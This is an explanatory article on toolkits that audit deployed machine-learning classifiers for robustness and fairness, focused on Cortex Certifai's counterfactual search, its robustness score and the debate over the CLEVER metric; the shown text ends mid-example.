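# Toolkits that audit deployed machine-learning models for robustness and fairness, and what counterfactual scores can establish

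## What an audit toolkit is given and what it returns

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. An audit toolkit is software that tests such a model by running it on a file of cases and turning the results into scores, usually for how often the model is right, how easily its decisions change and how it treats different groups. Some toolkits also find the smallest change to each person's data that would reverse the decision, and base their scores on those changes. Cortex Certifai, which the Texas company CognitiveScale launched in 2019, is the fullest early example.

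### The model and what the auditor can see of it

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "approved" and "refused". Many classifiers first compute a number for each case and then compare it with a cut-off, the decision threshold. Take a lender who adds an applicant's income, in units of $10,000, to the applicant's years in their current job, and approves the loan when the total is at least 8. With x for income and y for years, the rule is:

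approve if x + y ≥ 8

An applicant with $40,000 and 2 years scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the lender refuses. On a chart of income against years, the line x + y = 8 separates the approvals from the refusals and is called the decision boundary. Real models often have dozens of inputs, too many for anyone to draw the boundary, but it still exists.

An auditor with black-box access can send the model an applicant and read its answer, but cannot see the rule behind it. If the model returns a refusal for $40,000 and 2 years and an approval for $60,000 and 2 years, the boundary lies somewhere between them. This access is enough to test almost any system that gives answers on demand. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* lists rule-based systems, statistical models and neural networks among those Certifai can test. A model that outputs a number, such as a credit score, first needs a cut-off to turn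 the number into a decision; CognitiveScale's example is a score of 650.

The auditor also needs an evaluation dataset, which is the set of cases on which the toolkit runs the model. The scores are averages over these cases, so CognitiveScale treats robustness, explainability and fairness as joint properties of a model and its application, and the dataset has to be representative of that application. The lender's rule, for example, would look fragile on a dataset in which every applicant scores 7, because they would all be close to the boundary, but the same rule would look robust if every applicant scored 15.

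A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which the auditor groups people in a fairness test. The lender's rule has no input for sex, but the auditor can still compare men with women if the evaluation dataset records it. *Certifai* (2020), a short paper by Henderson, Sharma and colleagues that demonstrates the toolkit, also notes that the model need not use the protected attribute. The user can hide a column from the model and still group people by it, as CognitiveScale's *Scan Definition Reference* documents. The user also chooses the attributes, and Certifai tests only the groups that the user names.

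### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

If the refused applicant had $60,000 instead of $40,000, with the same 2 years in the job, the total would be 8 and the model would approve. This altered applicant is a counterfactual explanation of the refusal, meaning a version of the input that is close to the original but gets a different decision. The explanation describes how the model behaves, and anyone who can query the model can check it.

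In causal inference, by contrast, a counterfactual is what would have happened to this person if some fact about them had been different, including the effects of that change on other facts. This applicant may be able to earn $60,000 only by changing employers. Their years in the job would then drop to 0, the total would be 6 again, and the lender would refuse them again, even though the counterfactual explanation was correct.

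Henderson and colleagues draw this distinction in a footnote, writing that a good counterfactual explanation "does not assume anything causal about the world". But in the press release that launched the product, CognitiveScale (2019) said that one of the questions Certifai answers is what people with an unfavourable outcome can do to change it. The answer depends on what happens when a person acts, which a search over model inputs cannot establish alone. Users can partly address this by restricting the search, for instance by forbidding any change to age or allowing a value only to rise. But each restriction applies to a single input, so none can express that a rise in this applicant's income resets the years in the job.

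### One scan from start to finish

CognitiveScale supplied a sample case with Certifai, "Banking: Loan Approval", and CognitiveScale's *Scan Verification* gives the case's complete set-up. The model is a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests to the inputs. The data come from the German Credit dataset, a public file of people who took out bank loans.

The developer first makes the model available at a web address. CognitiveScale's *Prepare model endpoints for scanning* does this with two scripts, one that trains the sample models and one that serves the decision tree on the developer's own machine. Certifai sends rows of data to that address and gets predictions back. Because the exchange uses HTTP, the model can be written in any programming language, but it has to prepare the raw data itself.

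Certifai also takes three data files. It computes the robustness, fairness and explainability scores from an evaluation dataset of 1,000 rows, and accuracy and two related measures from a test file of 301 rows. The third file contains 100 people for whom the developer wants individual explanations. Only the accuracy measures depend on how the loans actually turned out. The scores that Certifai builds from counterfactual explanations depend on the model's own decisions, so a model could do well on all of them and still be bad at predicting who repays.

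The scan definition combines these pieces in a text file of named settings, written in YAML. CognitiveScale's *Define and run scans locally* describes a command that drafts the file by prompting the developer with a few questions and inferring each column's type. In the sample, it classifies loan duration and amount as numeric. The developer then adds what the command can't infer: the model's address, the column with the true outcomes, the groups for the fairness test, and the meaning of the model's outputs. Here 1 means "loan granted" and 2 means "loan denied", and the developer marks 1 as favourable. The full sample compares people by age and by a column named "status", and prevents the search from changing either.

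"Loan denied" is the scan author's name for a prediction of bad credit risk. According to the sample's description, every row represents a person who took a loan, and the task is to sort these people into good and bad risks.

Before the scan, a validation command catches mistakes of form, such as a fairness group based on a column that does not exist, and a test command confirms that the model responds. Neither could catch a developer's mistake in marking the wrong outcome as favourable. The scan then sends the model repeated batches of altered applicants, using a genetic search to find ones that are close to the original but reverse the decision. CognitiveScale warns that scanning the sample can take up to 120 minutes. Commercial runs took longer. In AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap*, Manoj Saxena, the company's executive chairman, described running a client's data in slightly different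 forms hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, over six to eight hours or sometimes tens of hours.

The scores particular to Certifai require a live model that can return predictions for hypothetical people. Saxena also told clients that they need only hand over the data that go into the model and the outcomes that come out, which somewhat understates this requirement. Certifai has a mode for users who have only a file of past decisions, but CognitiveScale says this mode omits the robustness score, the explainability score and the counterfactual-based fairness score. It still provides accuracy, ordinary comparisons of outcomes between groups, data statistics and a limited form of individual explanation.

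After a scan, Certifai writes up to six report files for each model. According to CognitiveScale's *Run sample scans*, they cover robustness, fairness, explainability, individual explanations, performance and the trust index, a weighted average of the other scores. The files are in JSON, a structured text format better suited to programs than to human readers. Users can also open the console, a set of web pages that shows competing models side by side as coloured bars. They can view the results by model or by type of score, and page through the individual explanations, which show each person's original values next to the changed ones.

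CognitiveScale's *Navigate in Console* also describes a button for downloading the counterfactual explanations behind the scores. The button appears only if the developer turned on saving before the scan, and saving is off by default. A colleague who later doubts a fairness score and wants to see the altered applicants it is based on may well have to ask for a new scan.

### Who was meant to read the report

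Henderson and colleagues intend the toolkit for model developers, who can use it to choose between models before deployment or to scan a live model repeatedly. Developers can then share the results with others, such as risk officers and the individuals affected by the model's decisions. In CognitiveScale's product documentation, *What is Certifai?*, data scientists define the scans, and business decision makers and compliance officers use the scores to check whether a model meets the required thresholds. The documentation does not list affected individuals, such as refused applicants, among the readers of the results.

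Because of this division of labour, a Certifai scan is an internal audit by default. The people who built the model also choose the evaluation dataset, the groups and the restrictions on the search, and the numbers the compliance officer sees depend on those choices.

### Where Certifai came from and what became of it

CognitiveScale announced Certifai on 16 September 2019 as "the industry's first AI vulnerability detection and risk management product". The company had worked on it for more than two years, first with the Canadian government and then with banks, insurers and healthcare companies. It offered the product to selected customers by invitation. The announcement focused mainly on the AI Trust Index, which the company compared to FICO, the credit score American lenders use. The index was meant to rate any black-box decision model on fairness, explainability, robustness, data rights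 and compliance.

The claim to be first holds only on a narrow reading, because IBM had released AI Fairness 360, a free library of fairness tests, a year earlier. Henderson and colleagues make a more careful claim, that the research behind Certifai was the first to use counterfactual explanations to evaluate robustness, fairness and explainability together. By the time of their paper, the index averaged performance, robustness, fairness and explainability, and no longer included data rights and compliance. The omission is unsurprising, because querying a model cannot reveal whether a company had the right to use its training data.

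CognitiveScale credited the index to AI Global, a non-profit, working with the company, academics and industry groups. The two organisations had close ties. AI Global later became the Responsible AI Institute, which lists its founders as the University of Texas at Austin, USAA, Anthem, CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation. USAA and Anthem also invested in CognitiveScale, and several of the Certifai paper's authors worked at the university. The Responsible AI Institute's *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding* quotes Manoj Saxena as the non-profit's chairman. The index was therefore not a standard set independently of CognitiveScale, though this does not make it wrong.

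Tecnotree, a Finnish supplier of software to telecom operators, bought CognitiveScale's assets on 10 December 2022, including Certifai and 108 granted patents (Tecnotree, 2022). On 15 April 2024 an administrator archived CognitiveScale's public code collection, including the Certifai examples, with a notice that it is no longer maintained. Tecnotree was still marketing Certifai in 2026 as a governance platform for telecom companies, with functions including explainability, bias detection and continuous monitoring.

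### Other toolkits

Maintenance also varies among toolkits similar to Certifai. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Poland, 2022) counts more than 70 fairness metrics and ten methods for reducing bias in AI Fairness 360. The latest release listed in piwheels' *aif360* is from April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* shows 210 open issues and no code changes for more than a year. Fairlearn, another Python library, has been updated more recently, with a new version from June 2026 listed in piwheels' *fairlearn*. Its user guide covers metrics for each group, confidence intervals for those metrics, and mitigation methods.

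Google built the What-If Tool to let people probe a model without writing code, as Google Research's *The What-If Tool* explained at its launch. RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* lists its last release as October 2021. SageMaker Clarify is a paid service on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* describes its main outputs as bias metrics and feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, but existing customers can still use it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*.

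*Explabox* (Robeer, Bron and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest toolkit in the group, which comes from the Netherlands National Police and audits models that classify or score text. Its developers built it because a full audit otherwise required combining several specialised libraries. The *explabox* page on pepy.tech dates the latest version to October 2025.

| Toolkit | Takes in | Returns | Upkeep |
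|---|---|---|---|
| Certifai | Live model, evaluation dataset, scan definition | Scores for robustness, fairness, explainability and performance; trust index; counterfactual explanations | Public code archived in 2024; Tecnotree sells the product |
| AI Fairness 360 | Data with outcomes or predictions, and protected attributes | Fairness metrics; bias-reduction methods | Last release April 2024 |
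| Fairlearn | True outcomes, predictions, group membership | Metrics for each group; bias-reduction methods | Maintained; release in June 2026 |
| What-If Tool | Model and dataset | Interactive charts; cases the user can edit and rerun | Last release October 2021 |
| SageMaker Clarify | Dataset, configuration file, model for most analyses | Bias metrics, feature attributions, visual report | Closed to new customers since July 2026 |
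| Explabox | Text model that Python can call, and data | Statistics, performance metrics, explanations, sensitivity tests | Release in October 2025 |

Certifai can audit a model by querying it, without access to its internals. Henderson and colleagues use this to distinguish it from other toolkits, but they overstate the contrast, since the group metrics in AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn need only a table of past decisions. Those metrics can show, for example, that a lender's model refused 40% of women and 30% of men. Certifai also tries to measure how far each refused applicant was from approval, so it has to find the nearest version of each applicant that the model would approve.

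## Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

Certifai treats this search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's data, c an altered version of it, f(x) and f(c) the model's decisions on the two, and d(x, c) the distance between them. The task is to:

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

The solution is the closest c to x that gets a different decision. If the model has more than two classes, the user can also ask for a particular class. The refused applicant from earlier has an income of 4 (in units of $10,000) and 2 years in the job, written (4, 2). If distance means the change in income plus the change in years, the closest approved version is at distance 2, because income plus years has to rise from 6 to 8. Anyone who knows the lender's rule can calculate this directly, but a toolkit with black-box access has to find it by trial and error.

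### Certifai's genetic search

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) described the method in a preprint, *CERTIFAI*, and changed some details for a conference paper in 2020. The method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers and improves it over many rounds, or generations. For the refused applicant it would run like this:

1. Certifai generates random points and keeps those that get the other decision. Three of them might be (9, 5), (6, 5) and (7, 2), all of which the lender would approve.
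2. Each candidate gets a fitness of 1/d(x, c), so closer candidates score higher. The distances here are 8, 5 and 3, which makes (7, 2) the fittest. Certifai selects the candidates with the best scores.
3. Mutation, with a probability of 0.2, changes some of a candidate's values arbitrarily. It might turn (9, 5) into (2, 5).
4. Crossover, with a probability of 0.5, swaps values between candidates. If (6, 5) and (7, 2) swap their years, they become (6, 2) and (7, 5).
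5. Certifai runs the model on the new candidates and discards any that the lender would refuse. It drops (2, 5), whose total is only 7, and keeps (6, 2), which is at distance 2.
6. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of generations, and Certifai then returns the fittest candidate.

The search does not check whether a smaller change would also reverse the decision. It stops after a set number of generations, which Sharma and colleagues chose by trying several values. In their experiment on diabetes risk, they used 500 candidates and 300 generations, or roughly 150,000 predictions for one person. On Adult, a file of US census records, they used 1,000 candidates and 500 generations, which helps explain why scans take hours.

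### Distance and constraints

A change in dollars can't be added to a change in years until someone decides how many dollars count as much as one year. When Certifai has the training data, it divides each numerical change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value. For categorical inputs, such as the purpose of a loan, it only checks whether the value has changed.

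The two versions of the paper combine these parts differently. In the preprint, each part carries a weight equal to its share of the inputs:

d(x, c) = (share of numerical inputs) × (numerical distance) + (share of categorical inputs) × (categorical distance)

In the conference paper, Sharma and colleagues add the two distances without weights. The German Credit data from the sample scan have 3 numerical and 17 categorical inputs by one count, so the weighted formula multiplies the numerical distance by 0.15 and the categorical distance by 0.85. Suppose one candidate has a numerical distance of 1 and no categorical change, while another has a categorical distance of 0.5 and no numerical change. The second candidate is closer under simple addition (0.5 against 1), but the first is closer under the weighted formula (0.15 against about 0.43).

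The diabetes experiment shows why users fix some inputs or limit them to a permitted range. For one patient whom the model rated as at risk, the unconstrained search lowered the body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which no one could safely reach. For a second patient, it raised the age from 34 to 44. With ranges in place, the search lowered the first patient's glucose from 115 to 71 instead. (The preprint's text gives the drop as 34, but the values in its table differ by 44.)

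Both unconstrained answers describe the model correctly, but a patient can't use either of them. A developer might well learn more from the second, because it shows that the model rates someone as safer at 44 than at 34 with everything else equal.

Constraints can also increase the smallest distance, but never reduce it, because they only remove candidates from the search. Two scans of the same model under different constraints are therefore not directly comparable. If the constraints are too tight, Certifai finds no answer and prompts the user to widen the ranges.

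*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) presents a rival genetic search with a small language for rules that connect inputs, which Certifai's restrictions cannot do. One rule requires that a person who gains a higher degree also becomes more than four years older. An analyst could use the same language to require that a rise in income resets the years in the job to 0. That would rule out the misleading advice to the refused applicant, but the analyst still has to know that the rule is true.

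### Other ways to search

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) designed NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) to return an answer for every input. The method starts from a real case instead of random points. It finds the closest training case that the model correctly placed in the other class, then copies that case's values into the applicant's record one at a time, choosing the most useful value at each step, until the decision changes.

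Suppose the refused applicant's nearest approved neighbour is (7, 3). Copying the neighbour's income gives (7, 2), with a total of 9, and copying the years gives (4, 3), with a total of 7. The version of NICE designed to make few changes picks the copy that moves the model's score furthest, so it copies the income and stops, giving an answer of $70,000 at distance 3. A raise to $60,000 would have been enough, but NICE can only use values that the neighbour has. It always finds an answer, because in the worst case it copies everything and ends up with the neighbour. NICE needs the training data and the model's numerical scores, whereas Certifai can work from decisions alone.

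Other methods return a set of changes instead of a single best one. A user may want a change that is small, involves few inputs and produces a realistic person, but these aims often conflict. Multi-objective search, which Brughmans and colleagues trace to work by Dandl and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm to look for good trade-offs. It keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The resulting set suits a person choosing between options, but an auditor who wants one distance per person still has to pick one candidate from it.

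Exact solvers come closest to finding the smallest change that reverses a decision. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) presents MACE, which translates the model into a logical formula and calls a general-purpose solver repeatedly until it locates, to a chosen accuracy, the nearest counterfactual. Despite its name, MACE requires the model's code, so an outside auditor can't use it. It can also be slow. Schleich and Zhang found that MACE took 30 minutes on average to explain one decision by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, so they used a single tree for their comparison instead.

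| Method | Where it starts | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifai | Random points with the other decision | Decisions | Any answer it returns reverses the decision |
| NICE | Nearest real case with the other decision | Scores and training data | An answer for every case |
| GeCo | The person's own record | Decisions or scores, and a dataset | Any answer it returns reverses the decision |
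| MACE | A formula built from the model | The model's code | The nearest answer, to a set accuracy |

Published comparisons do not settle which method finds the closest answers. Schleich and Zhang ran five methods with a decision tree on 5,000 people from each of two datasets. GeCo's answers were the closest on average, closer even than MACE's, possibly because MACE is only guaranteed to be accurate to within a tolerance. Schleich and Zhang's version of Certifai took 5.6 times as long as GeCo and gave more distant answers. But they had no access to Certifai's code and wrote their own variant, which started from approved people in the dataset instead of random points. That choice explains why the variant found no answer for 2.1% of the Adult cases, and it may also have affected the distances.

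Brughmans and colleagues then tested ten methods, including four versions of NICE, on 40 datasets and got nearly the opposite result for GeCo. GeCo found answers for fewer than half of the cases and came last for closeness, while two versions of NICE shared first place. The scoring somewhat exaggerates GeCo's failure, since a method that found no answer got the worst rank for that case. The test did not include Certifai. In both papers the new method won, which is the usual pattern according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

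### Hardness and incompatible axioms

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what mathematicians have proved about it for different kinds of model. Efficient exact methods exist for single decision trees and for linear rules like the lender's. For ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, and for ensembles of trees, the problem is NP-hard. An efficient method that always solved it would also solve a large family of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution, which would prove that P = NP.

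Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximately closest answer. They score each candidate by adding two penalties, one for missing the desired output and one for the size of the change. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The result covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

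These are worst-case results for yes-or-no inputs. They establish that for some models no efficient search works, but not how well a genetic search does on an ordinary credit model. Artelt and colleagues call for more work on average cases and on continuous inputs. The decision tree in Certifai's sample scan is also one of the easy models, because each branch of a tree ends in a region of inputs that all get the same decision. A developer who has the tree can compute the distance from an applicant to every region with the other decision and keep the smallest. That would be a quick way to check the genetic search before relying on it for models where no such check exists.

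Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked a different question, namely which properties an explanation method can have at the same time. They wrote down nine desirable properties, or axioms, and found seven combinations that no method can satisfy. One of these combinations requires that:

- every case gets an explanation;
- no explanation is empty;
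- everyone with the same decision gets the same explanations;
- an explanation contains only values that the person does not already have.

The conflict arises, for example, when a lender approves only people with both a high income and a long time in their job. Some refused applicants already have a high income, and others have already been in their job a long time. Neither value would be a change for all of them, so no single explanation can serve everyone.

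Amgoud and Cooper show that methods which pick the closest counterfactual all belong to one family, although closeness is not among the nine axioms. The explanations these methods give reverse the decision for the person in question, but not necessarily for anyone else. For example, an income of $60,000 gets the refused applicant approved with 2 years in the job, but the original lender would refuse someone with the same income and only 1 year. This limits how far an auditor can generalise from individual explanations to a rule about the model.

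### Why a search can only overstate the distance

Whatever answer a search returns, the auditor can run it through the model and confirm that it reverses the decision. It is therefore one of the candidates in the optimisation problem, and its distance cannot be smaller than the minimum:

distance found ≥ true minimum distance

A heuristic search, which is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance. If Certifai stopped at (7, 2), it would report a distance of 3 for the refused applicant when the smallest distance is actually 2. These errors always overstate the distance, so averaging over many people does not cancel them out. A short or badly tuned search makes a model's decisions look harder to reverse than they are. If the search does worse for one group than for another, the difference can look like unfair treatment by the model.

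Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in the conference paper that their search may miss the smallest change, and argue that any practical method for arbitrary models has the same limitation. The hardness results largely support this. Checking whether a given change is the smallest is also hard. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for models written as logical formulas, it is quick to confirm that a change reverses the decision, but confirming that no smaller change would do so is co-NP-complete. Finding one smaller change that reverses the decision is enough to show that the original wasn't the smallest, but nobody knows an efficient way to verify in general that a change is the smallest.

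An auditor can still tighten the bound, most simply by running several searches with different settings or methods and keeping the smallest distance for each person. This is valid because every result is an upper bound. An auditor can also test the search on artificial models with a known answer. Schleich and Zhang did this for GeCo with rules that required up to 12 inputs to change, and its distances stayed close to the optimum.

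Comparing the scan's results with each other can also reveal search failures. Suppose the scan reports a distance of 2 for the applicant at (4, 2), with the answer (6, 2), and a distance of 5 for a second refused applicant at (4, 1). The two applicants are only 1 apart, and (6, 2) is also an approved version of the second applicant, at distance 3, so the search missed a closer answer. If two people receive the same decision and face the same constraints, their true distances differ by at most the distance between the two people. When a pair's reported distances break this rule, the search has failed, and finding such pairs takes no further queries to the model.

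### More than one nearest answer

Several changes can tie for smallest, so even a perfect search may not have a unique answer. The refused applicant can add $20,000 of income, two years in the job, or any mix that is also at distance 2, such as $10,000 and one year. A genetic search returns whichever it reaches, and another run may return a different one.

Changing the scale breaks the tie, but arbitrarily. If two years count as one unit, the nearest answer changes only the years, and the distance falls to 1. If $20,000 counts as one unit, the nearest answer changes only the income. With the original scale and straight-line distance, the nearest answer changes the income by $10,000 and the years by one, at a distance of about 1.41. The lender's rule is the same in every case. Since Certifai takes its scale from the spread of the training data, the advice an applicant gets can depend on how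 much other people's incomes and job histories vary.

People who are almost identical can also get different advice. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least $60,000 or at least 4 years in the job. One applicant has $41,000 and 2 years, and another has $40,000 and 2.1 years. If $10,000 and one year each count as one unit of distance, the smallest change that would get the first applicant approved is earning $19,000 more, and for the second it is staying 1.9 years longer. The advice differs, but the distance is 1.9 in both cases, so an unstable explanation does not imply an unstable score.

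Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measured this kind of instability by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input and recording how far the nearest counterfactual moved. With softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, the median shift was 10.16 on a wine dataset, 24.04 on a breast cancer dataset and 53.71 on a handwritten digit dataset. They also proved that for a linear model with n inputs, the expected squared shift is n − 1, which they call a curse of dimensionality.

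These figures are less bad than they sound, because the counterfactual moved about as far as the case itself. Noise of this size moves each input by about 0.8 on average, which adds up to about 24 over the 30 inputs of the breast cancer data. The same is true in the theorem, where the expected squared length of the noise is n, slightly more than the shift in the answer. The experiment does show that other choices of counterfactual can be steadier. When the search had to stay in regions where real data are common, the median shift fell from 10.16 to 1.87 on the wine data, but only to 22.48 on the breast cancer data. These more realistic counterfactuals are usually further from the original case, and they may also be more likely to remain valid after the model is retrained.

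Disagreement between methods is easier to show. Schleich and Zhang tested several on a 49-year-old woman from the Adult data who worked 16 hours a week in a service job and whom the models placed in the lower income class. For a decision tree, GeCo raised her capital gains from 0 to 4,787. MACE raised them to 4,826 and added a capital loss of 20. A third method, which changes randomly chosen inputs, set her capital gains to 7,688 and her capital loss to 1,380. Schleich and Zhang's own versions of Certifai and the What-If Tool found no answer, because no one in the dataset met all the constraints. For a neural network, GeCo changed her education to a master's degree and added four years to her age. DiCE, which aims to offer diverse answers, changed eight inputs, including her sex.

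The pattern holds beyond this one case. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, GeCo changed an average of 1.27 inputs per person, while the other four methods changed between 2.98 and 3.97. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten algorithms produced widely varying explanations for a single applicant in Australian credit data. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that even one method can return several valid explanations for the same person. A lender could therefore choose the explanation that suits it best, such as one that leaves out an embarrassing input. The applicant could confirm that the explanation is correct without learning what the lender left out.

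## Distance to the decision boundary as a robustness score

Certifai's robustness score is the average of the distances that its search finds. Sharma and colleagues call it the CERScore, short for Counterfactual Explanation-based Robustness Score:

CERScore = average of d(x, c*) over the evaluation dataset

Here c* is the closest counterfactual explanation that the search found for x. Sharma and colleagues reason that a model is harder to fool when its decisions take larger changes to reverse, so they treat a higher score as a sign of a more robust model.

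Suppose the lender from the earlier examples has four applicants. It refuses those at (4, 2) and (1, 3), whose totals are 6 and 4, and approves those at (7, 3) and (6, 6), whose totals are 10 and 12. The boundary is at 8, so a perfect search would find distances of 2, 4, 2 and 4 (slightly more for the approved pair, whose totals must fall below 8). The CERScore is the average of these distances, about 3.

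### What the normalisation does

A distance of 3 means little without knowing how far apart applicants usually are. The normalised version, NCERScore, divides by the typical distance between two cases of the same class, with each class weighted by its share of the data:

NCERScore = CERScore ÷ average distance between two cases of the same class

The two refused applicants are 4 apart, as are the two approved ones, so the NCERScore is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The score can exceed 1, but here reversing a decision takes about three quarters of the change that would turn one applicant into another of the same class.

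Sharma and colleagues introduced this version to compare models trained on different datasets. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the ratio, but adding inputs that don't affect the decision can. Suppose the lender's file also records the time at the current address, which the rule ignores, and two applicants of the same class differ by 4 units on it. The average distance within a class rises to 8 and the NCERScore falls to 0.375, although the lender's decisions don't change. A dataset with many uninformative columns will therefore tend to produce low scores.

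According to CognitiveScale, its commercial product, Certifai, can also convert the normalised distance to a scale from 0 to 100, using a proprietary function that is non-linear but always rises with the distance. The conversion preserves the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them, so a buyer can't tell how much further from the boundary a model with 80 points is than one with 70.

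### The 2020 experiments

Sharma and colleagues first tried the score on three neural networks that classify photographs: Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They took 50 images from each of 100 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and searched for the smallest change that would move each image to the model's second most likely class. They compared the results with CLEVER, an older robustness score that requires access to the model's internals.

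| Model | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05 to 1.08 | 0.137 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06 to 1.09 | 0.151 |

Sharma and colleagues define the distance between two images as 1 divided by SSIM, a measure of how similar they look. SSIM is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones, so the distance scale starts at 1 rather than 0. A score of 1.17 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.85, and 1.06 to about 0.94, so in all three cases fairly small changes were enough to change the model's prediction.

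Both scores rank Inception-v3 first and ResNet-50 last, and Sharma and colleagues present this as evidence that their score works without access to the model's internals. The evidence is weak because three models can be ordered in only six ways. The intervals for ResNet-50 and MobileNet also overlap, and the 0.02 difference between their scores is about as large as its margin of error.

The interval for Inception-v3 is oddly wide for an average over 5,000 images. If Sharma and colleagues calculated it in the usual way, treating the images as independent, the distances had a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Since no distance can be below 1, a few images must have had very large distances. Seventeen images at a distance of 50 and the rest close to 1 would produce roughly these figures. Inception-v3's lead may therefore come from a handful of images, and the search could even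 have done badly on those.

The second experiment used the NCERScore on three small tabular datasets, on diabetes risk, breast cancer and iris species. The models were a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM), which here draws a smooth curved boundary between classes, and a neural network. Each cell gives the NCERScore, then the accuracy on test data.

| Model | Diabetes (768 cases, 8 inputs) | Breast cancer (569 cases, 32 inputs) | Iris (150 cases, 4 inputs) |
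|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.074; 73.25% | 0.081; 95.80% | 0.132; 95.67% |
| SVM | 0.387; 81.42% | 0.121; 96.50% | 0.235; 95.67% |
| Neural network | 0.486; 98.61% | 0.124; 96.50% | 0.241; 95.67% |

The iris results are the most informative because all three models are equally accurate, yet the tree's score is little more than half that of the others. The score evidently measures something that accuracy does not. In the 2019 preprint, Sharma and colleagues plot the boundaries for two of the four inputs and observe that the densest groups of flowers lie closer to the tree's boundaries. For the diabetes data, they instead attribute the tree's score to its poor separation of the classes, which leaves more cases near its boundary.

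The neural network has the highest score on every dataset, but its lead over the SVM is tiny on two of them (0.124 against 0.121, and 0.241 against 0.235). Sharma and colleagues give no intervals for these scores, so those two gaps don't show that the network is more robust than the SVM on those datasets.

### CLEVER and the dispute about it

A search gives an upper bound on the smallest distance to the decision boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score designed to estimate a lower bound on that distance.

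The idea rests on the scores that a classifier computes for each class before it picks the highest. Call the gap between the winning class and a rival the margin. If the margin is 3 and cannot shrink by more than 6 per unit of distance, then no change smaller than 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 can let the rival win. In general:

smallest change that reverses the decision ≥ margin ÷ steepest slope of the margin nearby

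The theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood, and nobody can check every point around an image with 150,000 inputs. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate it. For each image, they draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5, compute the slope at each point and keep the steepest from each batch. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, a reverse Weibull distribution describes batch maxima that have an upper limit. They fit this distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as the steepest slope. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score.

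Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Goodfellow's counterexample is a model that rounds its inputs before using them. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, which is flat everywhere except at the steps. CLEVER measures slopes at random points, which almost never land exactly on a step, so every measured slope is zero and CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust, however fragile it was before the rounding. The theorem does not cover functions that jump, but Goodfellow shows that replacing the steps with very steep ramps causes the same failure. Limited numerical precision can also flatten slopes by accident, and the user gets no warning.

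Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended CLEVER for network designers, who know whether their model rounds its inputs. Since rounding barely changes the input, a designer can compute the slope as if the rounding step passed the input through unchanged. The team tried this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet images. Neither cutting the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 nor JPEG compression inflated the score. The average against the second most likely class was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 with the reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

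The reply deals with rounding that the designer knows about. It does not help an outside auditor with black-box access, and it does not turn the estimate into a bound. In the original paper, Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the CW attack, a strong method for finding small changes that fool a network. For Inception-v3, CLEVER's estimate exceeded the distance of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, which a true lower bound cannot do. For the other two networks this happened on at most 4% of the images. Weng and colleagues add that the overshoot was usually small.

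The same tests weaken the comparison with the CERScore. Against the second most likely class, the attack needed an average distance of 0.212 for ResNet-50 and 0.190 for MobileNet, which makes ResNet-50 the more robust network by that measure. The CLEVER scores reverse the order, with 0.134 for ResNet-50 and 0.144 for MobileNet. Which network is more robust therefore remains unsettled, and the CERScore's agreement with CLEVER doesn't establish that its ranking is correct.

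Certifai's genetic search doesn't use gradients, so Goodfellow's staircase would not inflate its robustness score in this way. The score will still be too high if the search misses a closer counterfactual.

### What the average hides

In an example with two models and ten inputs, nine inputs are at distance 4 from the first model's decision boundary and one is at distance 0.1. All ten are at distance 3 from the second model's boundary.

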